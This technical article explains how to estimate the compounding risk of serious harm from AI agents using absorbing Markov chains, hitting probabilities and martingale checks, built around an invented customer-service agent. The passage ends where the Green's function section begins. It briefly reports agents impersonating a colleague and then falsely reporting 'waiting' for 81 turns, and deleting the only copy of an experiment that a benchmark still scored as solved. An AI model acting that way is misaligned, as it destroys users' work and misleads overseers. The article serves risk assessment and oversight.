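# Estimating how per-step failure risk compounds in AI agents with hitting probabilities and Green's functions of Markov chains

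## Why a small risk at each step is not enough to know the total risk

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. It reads the result of each action before it picks the next. Occasionally an action does serious damage. The chance of that at any one step may be tiny, but agents take a great many steps, and whoever runs one needs to know the chance over all of them. One way to estimate this is with a Markov chain, which describes a system that moves at random from one state to another. The hitting probability is the chance that the system ever reaches a chosen state, such as one that stands for serious harm. The Green's function is the expected number of times the system visits each of the other states before it stops, and it helps show where the risk comes from.

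### Steps, runs and deployments

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the cycle that Codex, the company's coding agent, runs. The software around the model puts the user's request into a prompt. The model reasons about it and calls a tool, the result goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. A step is one pass through this cycle, in which the agent decides, acts and observes the result. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, divided 2,518 recorded task attempts into steps. The attempts averaged 28 steps for repairing software, 33 for terminal work and 10 for analysing biological data, and the longest reached 200.

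A run is one attempt at one task, from its start to an ending. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call this an episode in *The Horizon Gap*. A deployment is all the steps and runs an agent carries out while in service, and deployments can now be very long. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that sleep most of the time, wake when an event arrives, do some work, save a record of it, and repeat this cycle indefinitely. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order, and waits three weeks for the goods.

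An agent can reach ten thousand steps in ordinary use. At 33 steps a run, that is about 300 runs, or a month of work at ten runs a day. Three agents working in parallel would get there in ten days. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week.

### The independent-steps formula

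The simplest estimate of the total risk assumes that every step carries the same chance p of serious harm, and that what happens at one step has no bearing on any other. The chance of getting through one step safely is then 1 - p. Independent chances multiply, so the chance of getting through two steps is (1 - p) × (1 - p), and the chance of getting through N steps is (1 - p)^N. Harm strikes somewhere along the way in all the remaining cases:

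chance of harm within N steps = 1 - (1 - p)^N

If the risk at each step is p = 0.01, the total risk after two steps is 1.99%, slightly under 2% because the second step matters only if the first went well. After 69 steps, the total exceeds one half. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same calculation in terms of success and finds that an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has less than an even chance of getting 69 right in a row.

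If an agent has a probability p = 0.0001 of causing serious harm at each step and takes 10,000 steps, adding the risks gives 100%. This is too high because it counts a deployment more than once if harm would have occurred at several steps. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n, where n is the number of steps, gives about 63%. An operator who runs the agent for a month, or 10,000 steps, is therefore more likely than not to see serious harm, even though most people would call an agent that fails once in 10,000 steps reliable. To keep the total risk to 1% over the same 10,000 steps, p has to be about one in a million.

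The hazard at a given step is the chance that harm occurs at that step, given that it has not occurred yet. The chance of getting through N steps without harm is the product of N factors, each of them 1 minus the hazard at that step. This follows from the chain rule of probability, and it holds however strongly the steps depend on one another. The formula is the special case that assumes every hazard equals p. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* proposed a constant hazard for agents' failures at tasks, by analogy with radioactive decay. Ord, whose hypothesis it was, has since dropped it in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

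### What the formula leaves out

Some steps are riskier than others. Much of what an agent does is reading files and running tests, where little can go wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates, from a sample of nearly a million tool calls, that 0.8% of actions appear irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls, judging each in isolation. Suppose that all the harm comes from those few actions, and that the average risk over all steps is still one in ten thousand. Then each irreversible action carries a risk of one in eighty, and 10,000 steps contain eighty of them, so the total risk is still 63%. But if the same agent moves to a job in which 4% of the actions are irreversible, the total rises above 99%, while an estimate that reuses the p measured on the old job would still be 63%.

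The number of steps in a run can be a poor guide to its risk. Wang and colleagues give an example from a public collection of runs, in which an agent in a simulated software company had to get the address of a code repository from a colleague, Alex Turner. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Of its 98 actions, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent, and those two caused the damage.

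Putting an agent's error rate into the formula overstates the total risk, because agents repair some of their errors. The mistake is easy to make because logs mostly contain errors and rarely, if ever, serious harm. Rahman and colleagues found that agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they had made a mistake. Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect of repair with invented numbers. At each step, a run with no error present has a 3% chance of picking one up, and an error still present has a 5% chance of becoming an irreversible failure. Without repair, the chance of avoiding failure for 100 steps is about 0.1. If the agent has a 25% chance of repairing an error at each step, the chance of avoiding failure rises to about 0.6. With the 3% error rate, the formula gives about 0.05, which is the chance of making no error at all.

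Some errors can't be undone once the agent makes them. In one of the runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long experiment, so weeks of computation were lost, but the benchmark scored the run as solved.

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N doesn't account for runs ending, which they usually do without harm. As the number of steps N grows, the total risk it gives approaches 100%, however small the per-step risk p is. But if each step has a 2% chance of finishing the task safely and a 0.01% chance of causing serious harm, only one run in 201, or about 0.5%, ends in harm, even with no limit on the length of a run. If the agent starts a new run whenever the last one finishes, however, its chance of causing serious harm within 10,000 steps is about 63%. A risk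 figure therefore means little unless we know whether it applies to a single run or a whole deployment.

Finally, one error can make the next more likely. Rahman and colleagues found that steps were roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong after a wrong step than after a correct one. Part of this difference may come from hard tasks, which produce wrong steps throughout, rather than from errors causing errors. Either way, the clustering affects the total risk. Suppose harm requires two wrong steps in a row, and a step after a correct one goes wrong 1% of the time. After a correct step, the chance that the next two both go wrong would be 1 in 10,000 if errors were independent, but about 1 in 830 if the first error made the second 12 times more likely. Clustering can also lower the risk, because when the same number of errors falls in fewer runs, more runs have none. The average error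 rate isn't enough to determine which effect is larger.

### Markov chains and absorbing states

In each of these cases, the risk at the next step depends on the agent's situation. A Markov chain can represent several situations, whereas the formula allows for only one. At every step, the system is in one state from a fixed list, and it moves to its next state (possibly the same one) with probabilities that depend only on its current state. The transition matrix is the table of these probabilities, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. Every row adds up to 1.

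The smallest chain of any use here has two states:

| Present state | Next: Working | Next: Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| Harm | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, a working agent has a 0.9999 chance of still working after the next step and a 0.0001 chance of having done serious harm. The second row shows that the system never leaves Harm once it has entered, which makes Harm an absorbing state. Working is a transient state, meaning that the system eventually leaves it for good. The only way to leave Working is through Harm, so harm is certain in the end. To avoid harm for N steps, the agent has to stay in Working N times in a row, which has probability 0.9999^N. This is the independent-steps formula again, so the formula describes a very simple Markov chain, with one working state and one absorbing state.

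A Markov chain with the states Normal, Error, Done and Harm can represent what the formula leaves out. The chance of harm can be higher from Error than from Normal, and the chance of staying in Error can be high. A move from Error back to Normal is a repair. Done is a second absorbing state that represents a safe ending, so harm is no longer certain.

An example from LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* shows the effect of a second ending. A drunk man walks along a street with his home at one end, a bar at the other, and three corners in between. At each corner he goes left or right with equal probability, and he stops when he reaches home or the bar. Although these odds are the same at every corner, his chance of ending up in the bar is one in four from the corner next to his home and three in four from the corner next to the bar. Likewise, two agents whose next steps are equally safe can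 have very different chances of eventually causing harm.

All this rests on the Markov assumption that the current state, as recorded, contains everything about the past that affects the chances of what comes next. The drunk satisfies this assumption by construction, but an agent may not. For 81 turns, a log of the states of the agent that wrote to the wrong colleague would read "waiting for a reply", just as it would for an agent that had written to the right person and was about to get an answer. A chain with a single Waiting state has to give both agents the same prospects. Splitting that state in two would help only if something in the log distinguished the two situations, and it might not, because the agent itself had not noticed the difference.

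Using a single table also means assuming that the probabilities are the same at step 10 and at step 10,000. *ReLiveGym* (2026), a test of agents over weeks of replayed events, includes a run in which an agent assigned to deliver a daily digest worked normally for the first week and then slept for the next three weeks. Nobody could have predicted this from a table fitted to the first week.

A. A. Markov introduced Markov chains in 1907, and the method for absorbing chains comes from Kemeny and Snell's *Finite Markov Chains* (1976), a textbook first published in 1960. Kemeny and Snell showed that the other quantities of interest can be computed by elementary operations from a single matrix, which they named the fundamental matrix. For a finite absorbing chain, that matrix is the Green's function. Littlewood (1979), in *Software Reliability Model for Modular Program Structure*, applied a related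 process to software reliability, and Cheung (1980), in *A User-Oriented Software Reliability Model*, applied Markov chains. Cheung observed that a program with known bugs can serve people well if they seldom use the broken parts. He combined the reliability of each module with measured probabilities of passing from one module to another, and worked out which modules most affected the reliability of the whole program. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) applies the method to logs of language-model agents, and treats the Markov assumption as something to test before anyone relies on the result.

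An operator who has fitted a Markov chain to a set of logs then needs to find out how likely the agent is to ever reach harm, and how far the chain can be trusted.

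## Choosing the states, the harmful state and the safe endings

Before fitting a Markov chain to logs of agent runs, an analyst has to decide which events count as harm, which endings count as safe, and how to group the remaining steps into states.

### What counts as harm

Harm should be an event that the operator would count as a serious loss even if the agent did everything right afterwards. Sending a customer's medical record to a stranger meets this test. A wrong edit to a file usually doesn't, because the agent or a colleague can restore the old version.

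In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) say an exact restoration is possible only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can already write it back without help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. They class any action that discloses something to outsiders as irreversible, even if the agent later deletes the message, because its readers may remember it. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, class a sent email as compensable, since the agent can send a correction. Both views are reasonable for different emails, because a correction repairs a wrong meeting time but doesn't make a stranger forget a medical record. Most emails do no harm even though they can't be recalled. Whoever labels the logs therefore has to look at what an email contained and who received it.

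An undo command is not enough to show that a mistake is reversible, even when the mistake is a file edit. Waghmare and Sufi applied an agent's edit to small test files and then restored a snapshot of the whole file. This worked every time if nobody else had changed the file, but if someone had edited it in the meantime, the restoration erased their work every time. A merge that removed only the agent's edit kept the later work if the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged if they were on the same line.

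Some mistakes are reversible only for a while. *POLAR* (2026), a system that scores how well an agent could undo an action, has a category for actions that can be reversed only within some bound, and it scores them zero once the bound no longer holds. For example, a wrong deletion is an error while a backup exists, but it becomes harm if the backup expires, even if the agent does nothing more.

People who apply written definitions can still disagree. Sufi rated 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed. The resulting ratings matched the project's own draft list for 75 tools and were more severe for 67, partly because of different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. An operator should settle such assumptions before anyone labels the logs, because otherwise the harm rate will depend on who labels them.

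A serious event can also be treated as absorbing when it is temporary. If a payment system goes down for an hour, the operator may want to know the chance of that ever happening, even though the system comes back. Making the outage absorbing doesn't change this chance, which depends only on what happens before the first arrival. It only discards what comes later, such as the recovery and any repeat. Different kinds of harm can each have their own absorbing state, and the chances of ending in each one add up to the total chance of harm.

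### The running example

An invented customer-service agent will serve as the example from here on. It looks up customers' records, edits them and writes to customers. Its runs have four states:

- Normal: the run is under way and contains no uncorrected mistake.
- Error: the run contains a mistake that someone could still put right, such as a wrong edit to a record with a saved earlier version, or a draft addressed to the wrong customer.
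- Done: the run has stopped without harm, and nothing it left behind can still cause any.
- Harm: a customer's private data has reached an outsider, or the agent has destroyed records that had no backup.

| Present state | Next: Normal | Next: Error | Next: Done | Next: Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Error | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Done | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

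From Error, the agent has a 25% chance of repairing the mistake at the next step. The run has a 4% chance of stopping safely, for instance because a person notices the wrong address and takes over, and a 1% chance of ending in harm, for instance because the agent sends the draft. The chance of going straight from Normal to Harm is zero because this agent writes a message in one step and sends it in another. For an agent that could do both in a single step, that probability would have to be above zero.

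The estimated risk depends heavily on the definition of harm. A run in Normal is twice as likely to move to Error as to Done, so two runs in three contain at least one error. An operator who counted every error as harm would put the risk at 67%, even though a run that leaves Error goes to Harm only one time in thirty.

Reviewers can label the steps after the run is over, so the Error state can include mistakes the agent never noticed. But they have to judge each step by what was true at the time, not by how the run ended. If they look for mistakes only in runs that went badly, they will miss the ones the agent repaired and overestimate how dangerous Error is.

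### Why a safe ending has to be a state

Suppose the operator leaves out Done and rescales the other probabilities so that each row still adds up to 1. At each step, a run in Normal then has about a 4.1% chance of moving to Error, and a run in Error has about a 1.04% chance of moving to Harm. From either state, the chance of reaching Harm within two steps is at least 0.04%, and the agent faces this risk again every two steps for as long as it runs. After 20,000 steps, its chance of having avoided harm is below 1.5% and keeps falling towards zero.

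LibreTexts proves the general result in the same way. If every state of a finite chain has some path to an absorbing state, the chain reaches an absorbing state with probability 1. If Harm is the only absorbing state, eventual harm is therefore certain. This follows from the choice of states, whatever probabilities we estimate from the logs. A safer agent would take longer to reach Harm, but its eventual probability of harm would still be 1. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) uses such a chain, which gives an eventual risk of 1 from every state.

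Analysts often add a small count to every possible move, as *Measuring the Unmeasurable* does, so that a rare move missing from the logs doesn't get a probability of zero. This gives every state a path to Harm. If the chain has no safe ending, the eventual harm probability will then be 1, even if the logs contain no harm.

In an estimate of harm, Done has to include runs that give up without doing damage as well as runs that succeed. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* has only two endings, success and fatal failure, which suits its purpose of estimating how often agents finish the job.

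A pause is not a safe ending if the work resumes afterwards. Anthropic used Claude to classify why its coding agent, Claude Code, stops. When the agent stopped by itself, the most common reason (35%) was to offer the user a choice between approaches. In 32% of interruptions by users, the user supplied missing context or corrections, and in 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone. Only the last of these looks like an ending, and the others need a transient state such as Waiting.

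If a run's log breaks off early, nobody knows how the run ended, so the operator should count the moves up to that point but not count the run as Done or as any other ending. If the agent has scheduled a mass email for the next morning, the run isn't safely over until the email has gone out and proved harmless.

### Three ways to build the other states

An expert can write a list of yes/no questions, known as predicates, whose answers at each step make up the state. For the customer-service agent, the questions might be whether a customer's record is open, whether a draft is waiting, and whether the draft has the right address. Three questions give eight combinations, and n questions give 2^n. The expert can remove the impossible ones. Here, two combinations have a right address but no draft, so removing them leaves six. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) builds its states this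 way.

Predicates have a plain meaning, and because an answer can change from yes to no and back, the chain can represent repair. They miss anything the expert didn't think to ask about. Having a language model write them is also risky. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language were correct in meaning.

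Another way is to use flags that can only rise, such as the most sensitive data the agent has read so far. Dhodapkar and Pishori use a five-level flag for data and a four-level flag for the most powerful tool used. Combined with a three-level measure of reversibility, these give 60 states. If an agent reads a password at step 3, the data flag is still raised when the agent writes to an outsider at step 300. The flags also keep the chain simple, since the data flag can rise at most four times and the tool flag at most three.

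The drawback is that the level of these flags can't decrease. If the operator changes the password, the old one no longer works, but the flag stays at the same level. In a long deployment, most flags will eventually reach their highest level and stop distinguishing one situation from another.

An algorithm can also find the states by clustering the logged steps. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* first turns each step into a list of numbers for features such as the type of tool, the error code and whether the step is a retry. It then groups the steps with Ward's method, which starts with each step in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the spread within groups. It chooses the number of groups using the silhouette score, which compares a step's distance from the rest of its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. The resulting states correspond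 to activities such as planning, calling a tool or retrying.

Clustering needs no list of questions and can find situations that no expert thought of. But steps that look alike can carry very different risks. Deleting a temporary file and deleting the only copy of a database may be calls to the same tool with the same result code. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses published summaries of agent failures to build a chain for ReAct, a common design in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Across the chain's six groups, the chance of fatal failure at the next step ranges only from 5.7% to 8.5%. Such small differences are of limited help in finding where the risk is highest. Clusters can also shift when new logs come in, so last month's states may no longer match this month's.

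Some methods make more use of the order of the steps. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds compact state machines from records of which kind of step directly follows which, and uses them to predict failure. *ATLAS* (2026) combines learning such machines with abstraction guided by a language model.

To estimate harm, it makes sense to start by listing the ways harm could happen and writing predicates for them. An accumulating flag is useful when what has happened can't be undone, and clustering can help find situations missing from the list. The running example is about as small as such a scheme can be, since it separates Normal from Error with one predicate, whether the run contains an uncorrected mistake.

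### What else the state may need

One predicate will rarely be enough, because the type of task can matter a great deal. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's data, 3% of runs for debugging code had a violation, compared with 100% of runs for research and communication.

The environment matters too, because closing a tab by mistake can be a passing error in one browser and a lasting loss in another. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Text in a plain text box came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. Text in a rich editor, which allows formatting, did not come back in any of the three.

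The state may also have to include what the agent has stored in memory, since a wrong note from last week can mislead it today, and the time already spent. Tracking time can add many states. One rule that Wang, Poskitt and colleagues monitor requires a self-driving car to move off within 100 control cycles once the light is green and the way is clear. They need 101 waiting states to count down those cycles, plus one state for when no countdown is running and one for a violation.

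Each addition multiplies the number of states. If the customer-service agent has four types of task, Normal and Error become eight states. Separating records with a backup from those without makes 16, and separating sound memory from faulty memory makes 32. Five bands of elapsed time bring the total to 160. The rows for Normal and Error in the original table have eight entries in total, while the rows for 160 transient states have 25,920. Many of these entries are zero because, for instance, the type of task doesn't change during a run.

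Adding states doesn't make the logs any larger. Dhodapkar and Pishori had 2,375 recorded moves to estimate their chain from. Spread evenly over 160 states, that would be about 15 moves per state. If harm follows 1% of the steps taken in a given state, there is an 86% chance that none of 15 steps will lead to harm. Dhodapkar and Pishori pooled their 60 states into five levels of risk before they estimated the table. The operator can also fit a separate chain for each type of task, which keeps each table small but still splits the logs.

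Leaving out a feature that matters is also a problem, because it lumps together situations with different prospects and can bias the risk estimate. A feature is worth adding if the probabilities of the next move differ noticeably between its values and the logs are large enough to show the difference.

### Fresh starts and memory that carries over

A run's starting state depends on what earlier runs left behind. Zhai and colleagues distinguish between the agent's context, meaning the information and beliefs it has built up, and the state of the outside world. The operator can always cut the context back to an earlier point but can only partly restore the world. If the last run left a wrong address in the customer database, the next one begins in Error even if its context is empty.

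The running example assumes that the operator restores everything between runs, so each run starts in Normal and ends for good in Done or Harm. Tests that rebuild the same simulated environment every time come close to this. Even then, the runs may not be independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* points out that they can share a prompt template, a cache or the difficulty of the task.

In other deployments, memory carries over between tasks. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes agents that keep their state across interactions lasting hours or days, and always-on agents may never start fresh. Finishing a task then only leads to the next one, which begins in Normal or Error depending on what remains from the last. Flags must carry over too. An agent that read private data on Monday may have copied it into its notes, so the operator can't reset the flag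 on Tuesday.

If every task leads to another, Done is no longer absorbing, which leaves Harm as the only absorbing state, and the eventual chance of harm is 1 again. This is correct for an agent that runs forever under the same table, but the result is the same for a careful agent and a reckless one. To compare them, the operator has to decide when the deployment ends, either by adding an absorbing state for the agent's retirement or by calculating the risk over a fixed number of steps.

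## Computing the chance of ever reaching harm

The table for the customer-service agent gives the chances for a single step, but a run can take any number of steps. An operator can still solve two equations to find the exact chance that a run ever reaches Harm.

### The first-step equations

Let h(x) be the hitting probability of Harm from state x. Then h(Harm) = 1, because a run in Harm has already reached it, and h(Done) = 0, because a run in Done never leaves it.

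For any other state, consider the next step. The run moves from x to some state y with probability P(x,y), and from then on its chance of reaching harm is h(y). Averaging over the possible next states gives

h(x) = sum over y of P(x,y) h(y)

Norris (1997), in *Markov Chains*, points out that equations like this rely on the Markov assumption that a run at y continues as if it had started there, whatever happened before.

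For the customer-service agent, the equations are

h(Normal) = 0.94 h(Normal) + 0.04 h(Error) + 0.02 × 0

h(Error) = 0.25 h(Normal) + 0.70 h(Error) + 0.04 × 0 + 0.01 × 1

The first equation simplifies to 0.06 h(Normal) = 0.04 h(Error), so h(Normal) is two thirds of h(Error). Substituting this into the second equation gives 0.30 h(Error) = 0.1667 h(Error) + 0.01. Therefore h(Error) = 0.01/0.1333 = 0.075, and h(Normal) = 0.05.

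Therefore, 5% of runs that start in Normal end in harm, although no run can go from Normal to Harm in a single step. From Error the chance is 7.5%. Of the runs that leave Error, one in thirty (3.3%) go straight to Harm. The other 4.2 percentage points come from the five in six that the agent repairs, which return to Normal and again have a 5% chance of harm. For the same reason, doubling the repair rate would not halve the risk. If the agent repaired errors at 50% of steps instead of 25%, and stayed in Error correspondingly less, h(Normal) would fall only to about 3.1%, because two in three repaired runs make another error before they finish.

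The chance of ever reaching harm depends on the relative chances of the moves out of each state, not on how long the agent stays there. From Normal, all that matters is that a move to Error is twice as likely as a move to Done. If the agent took ten times as many steps in Normal before making either move, its risk per run would be the same, but its risk per thousand steps would be much lower.

### Harmonic functions and the Dirichlet problem

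A function on the states is harmonic if its value at each non-absorbing state equals its expected value one step later. The function h is harmonic because it satisfies the first-step equations. The absorbing states form the boundary, where we choose the values. Finding a harmonic function with given boundary values is called the Dirichlet problem.

The original problem came from physics. *Random walks and electric networks* (Doyle and Snell, 2000) gives the example of a square metal sheet with a square hole in the middle. The outer edge is held at temperature 1 and the inner edge at temperature 0, and the problem is to find the temperature everywhere in between. The temperature at each interior point equals the average over any circle around that point that lies within the sheet. In a Markov chain, the average over possible next states replaces the average over a circle.

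The boundary values can be numbers other than 0 and 1, such as dollar losses. Suppose the 1% chance of going from Error to Harm consists of a 0.6% chance of a data leak and a 0.4% chance of lost records. A run from Normal then has a 3% chance of ending in a leak and a 2% chance of ending in lost records. If a leak costs $100,000 and lost records cost $20,000, the harmonic function with those boundary values is the expected loss, which is $3,400 for a run from Normal.

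For larger chains, a computer can solve the equations directly. The solution is h = GR, where G is the Green's function and R holds the chances of moving straight to Harm. Doyle and Snell compare this with two approximate methods on a small grid with five interior points. The Monte Carlo method simulates many random walks and counts how they end. With 10,000 walks from each point, its answers were within 0.006 of the exact ones. The method of relaxations starts with a guess and repeatedly replaces the value at each point with the average of its neighbours' values. It was correct to three decimal places after nine passes.

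On the customer-service chain, relaxation from a starting guess of zero takes nearly 200 passes to get within 0.0005 of the exact values, because the agent usually stays where it is, so each pass changes the estimates only a little. If we first remove the probability of staying put and rescale the other probabilities, nine passes are enough.

### Why there is only one answer

If the chain is finite and every state has a path to an absorbing state, h is the only solution to the equations, so solving them gives h. This follows from the maximum principle, by which a harmonic function takes its highest and lowest values on the boundary.

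To prove it, let M be the highest value of a harmonic function f, and suppose that f(x) = M at some non-absorbing state x. Since f(x) is an average of the values at the possible next states, and none of these exceeds M, they must all equal M. Repeating this argument along a path from x to an absorbing state shows that f equals M there too. The argument for the lowest value is the same.

Suppose that f and g are both harmonic and agree on the boundary. Their difference is also harmonic and is 0 on the boundary, so its highest and lowest values are both 0. Therefore f and g are equal everywhere. Doyle and Snell prove both principles this way for random walks on a line and a grid. Levin and Peres, in *Markov Chains and Mixing Times*, prove uniqueness for chains in which every state can reach every other. Nothing leads out of Done in the customer-service chain, but the proof still works because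 it only requires a path from every state to the boundary.

By a similar argument, at least one of the non-absorbing states with the highest h must have a direct move to Harm, unless h is zero at all of them. If none did, h at each of these states would be an average of values no higher than its own, and any possible move to a safer state would make that average too low. A run could then never leave the group, so it could never reach Harm and h would be zero. If a program's output puts all the riskiest states at least two steps from Harm, the output is wrong.

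### The electrical interpretation

Uniqueness also lets us interpret h as a voltage. Doyle and Snell consider a network of wires and a walker who leaves each point along a wire chosen with probability proportional to its conductance, which measures how easily current flows through it. If a battery holds Harm at 1 volt and Done at 0 volts, the voltage at every other point is the average of its neighbours' voltages, weighted by conductance. The voltages satisfy the same equations and boundary values as h, so they equal h.

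The circuit for the customer-service agent can have wires of conductance 1 between Normal and Error, 0.5 between Normal and Done, 0.16 between Error and Done, and 0.04 between Error and Harm. The voltage is then 0.05 at Normal and 0.075 at Error.

A wire conducts equally well in both directions, so this interpretation needs a reversible chain. In such a chain, we can give each state x a positive weight π(x) so that π(x)P(x,y) = π(y)P(y,x) for every pair of states. *Random walks on graphs* uses this common value as the weight of the connection between x and y. Because π is positive, a reversible chain that can move from x to y can also move back.

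An agent with irreversible actions doesn't meet this condition. After it reads a password, for example, it can't return to a state in which it hasn't read it. The running example has a circuit only because its one-way moves all lead to the battery's terminals and its two other states lead to each other. A chain can fail the condition even if all its moves are two-way, as in Levin and Peres's example of a walk around a ring that is more likely to go clockwise than anticlockwise. The first-step equations work for all these chains.

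### When the equations have other solutions

The uniqueness proof fails if some states have no path to the boundary. Suppose the customer-service agent could get stuck in an endless loop of checking its inbox, waiting, and checking again. The equations for these two states would reduce to h(Checking) = h(Waiting), which holds for any shared value. The correct value is 0, because an agent in this loop never reaches Harm. The University of Arizona's *Lecture 14 notes* (2020) exclude such cases by requiring that every state have a nonzero chance of reaching one of the endings. In a finite chain, this condition guarantees a unique solution.

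Forgetting to set h(Done) = 0 causes the same problem. The equation for Done is h(Done) = h(Done), which is true for any value c, and h(Normal) is then 0.05 + 0.95c. If c = 1, h(Normal) is also 1, so every run would seem to end in harm.

Norris proves that, in all these cases, h is the smallest non-negative solution of the equations with h(Harm) = 1. Let g be any non-negative solution. The equation for g(x) contains the values of g at the possible next states, and we can replace each of these using its own equation. After n such replacements, g(x) equals the chance of reaching Harm within n steps plus a remainder from runs that haven't reached Harm yet. The remainder can't be negative, so g(x) is at least the chance of reaching Harm within n steps. That chance rises to h(x) as n grows, so g(x) is at least h(x).

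The rule is most important when the number of states is infinite. Norris's example is a gambler playing against a casino with unlimited money, and the same mathematics can describe an agent that looks after copies of a database. At each step, it adds a copy with probability 2/3 or loses one with probability 1/3, and harm occurs when no copies are left. For i copies, the equation is

h(i) = (2/3) h(i+1) + (1/3) h(i-1), with h(0) = 1

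One solution is h(i) = (1/2)^i, and another is h(i) = 1 for every i, which would make losing the data certain. The first is the smallest solution, so an agent with one copy has a 50% chance of eventually losing the data, and an agent with ten copies has about a 0.1% chance.

The maximum principle doesn't apply here because the difference between the two solutions, 1 - (1/2)^i, keeps rising towards 1 as the number of copies grows but never reaches a maximum. Many runs never end because the number of copies keeps drifting upwards. The second solution includes all of those runs in the chance of harm.

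Harm was certain in a finite chain without a safe ending. This example has no safe ending either, but its chain is infinite and its risk can be small. If the agent were equally likely to add or lose a copy, it would eventually lose them all, a result known as gambler's ruin. The loss would also be certain if the agent could store at most 20 copies, because the chain would then be finite, though starting from one copy it would take about three million steps on average.

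Chains fitted to logs are finite, so in practice the extra solutions come from loops that never exit or reach Harm, and from end states where the analyst forgot to set h to 0. The analyst can avoid both problems by setting h to 0 at every state that has no path to Harm before solving for the rest.

### Why a correct forecast has no predictable drift

As a run moves from state to state, h gives the current chance that it will reach harm. For the customer-service agent, this chance starts at 5%, rises to 7.5% when the agent makes an error, and returns to 5% if it repairs the error. It ends at 100% if the run reaches harm and 0% otherwise.

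This forecast is a martingale, which means that its expected next value, given the history so far, equals its present value. From Normal, it has a 4% chance of rising by 2.5 percentage points and a 2% chance of falling by 5, so its expected change is zero. From Error, a 1% chance of rising by 92.5 points balances a 25% chance of falling by 2.5 and a 4% chance of falling by 7.5. The martingale property is the first-step equation in another form. It also makes sense intuitively, because if we expected the forecast to rise on average at the next step, we should raise it now.

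Doyle and Snell describe a martingale as a player's fortune in a fair game, and warn that the game can become unfair if the player chooses when to stop. A player with unlimited credit who bets pennies on a fair coin can wait until he is one penny ahead, which will eventually happen. Choosing when to stop can't change the average forecast in this way, because the forecast stays between 0 and 100%. For example, suppose the operator pauses every run when it first enters Error. Two thirds of runs pause with a forecast of 7.5% and the others finish safely with a forecast of 0, so the average is still 5%.

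The average has to include every run. In 95% of runs the forecast ends at 0, so anyone who looks only at safe runs will see it drift downwards. Levin and Peres show how the probabilities change when we select runs by their ending. For runs that end in harm, we multiply each P(x,y) by h(y)/h(x), and for runs that end safely, we use 1 - h in place of h. From Error, this gives:

| Next state | All runs | Runs that end in Harm | Runs that end in Done |
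|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 25% | 16.7% | 25.7% |
| Error | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Done | 4% | 0% | 4.3% |
| Harm | 1% | 13.3% | 0% |

An investigator who studied only the runs that ended in harm would conclude that a step in Error leads to harm 13.3% of the time, when the true figure is 1%.

### Checking a forecast against logs

The operator can use the martingale property to test a forecast. For each step in the logs, the operator subtracts the forecast made before the step from the forecast made after it. The operator then sorts the steps into groups, using only what was known before each step, and averages the changes in each group. If the forecast is correct, every average should be close to zero.

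Suppose a forecast doesn't depend on the agent's state and stays at 5% until the run ends. It gets the overall harm rate right, but sorting the steps by state shows that it drifts. From Normal, it falls by an average of 0.1 percentage points per step, because some runs finish safely. From Error, it rises by an average of 0.75 points.

The operator should run the test on different logs from the ones used to build the table. If the probabilities are the observed frequencies, the first-step equations make the average change from each state exactly zero in the original logs, even if the chain is a poor model of the agent.

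It also helps to sort the steps by something the states leave out, such as the type of task, the time since the run began, or whether the agent has already repaired an error. Suppose the agent's chance of moving from Normal to Error is 8% after a repair instead of 4%. For those steps, the forecast will rise by 0.1 points on average. About 400 steps are enough to put this average two standard errors from zero, where a standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance. The calculation is simple because the changes in a correct forecast are uncorrelated, even within the same run.

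The check is much weaker for steps from Error. A single harmful step raises the forecast by 92.5 points, so the average depends heavily on a few rare events. Detecting a drift of 0.1 points there would take nearly 36,000 steps. If the logs contain no harm, the forecast will seem to fall by an average of about 0.9 points per step from Error, even if the 1% chance of harm is correct. At that chance, a sample of 100 steps from Error would contain no harm 37% of the time.

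## Using the Green's function to find where the risk comes from

A run of the customer-service agent has a 5% chance of ending in harm. To reduce that risk, the operator needs to know how much each state contributes to it, and how much it would fall if the agent made fewer errors or repaired more of them. Both depend on how many steps a run spends in each state.

### Counting visits

Let Q be the part of the transition matrix for moves among the transient states. For the customer-service agent, it is

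| Present state | Next: Normal | Next: Error |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Error | 0.25 | 0.70 |

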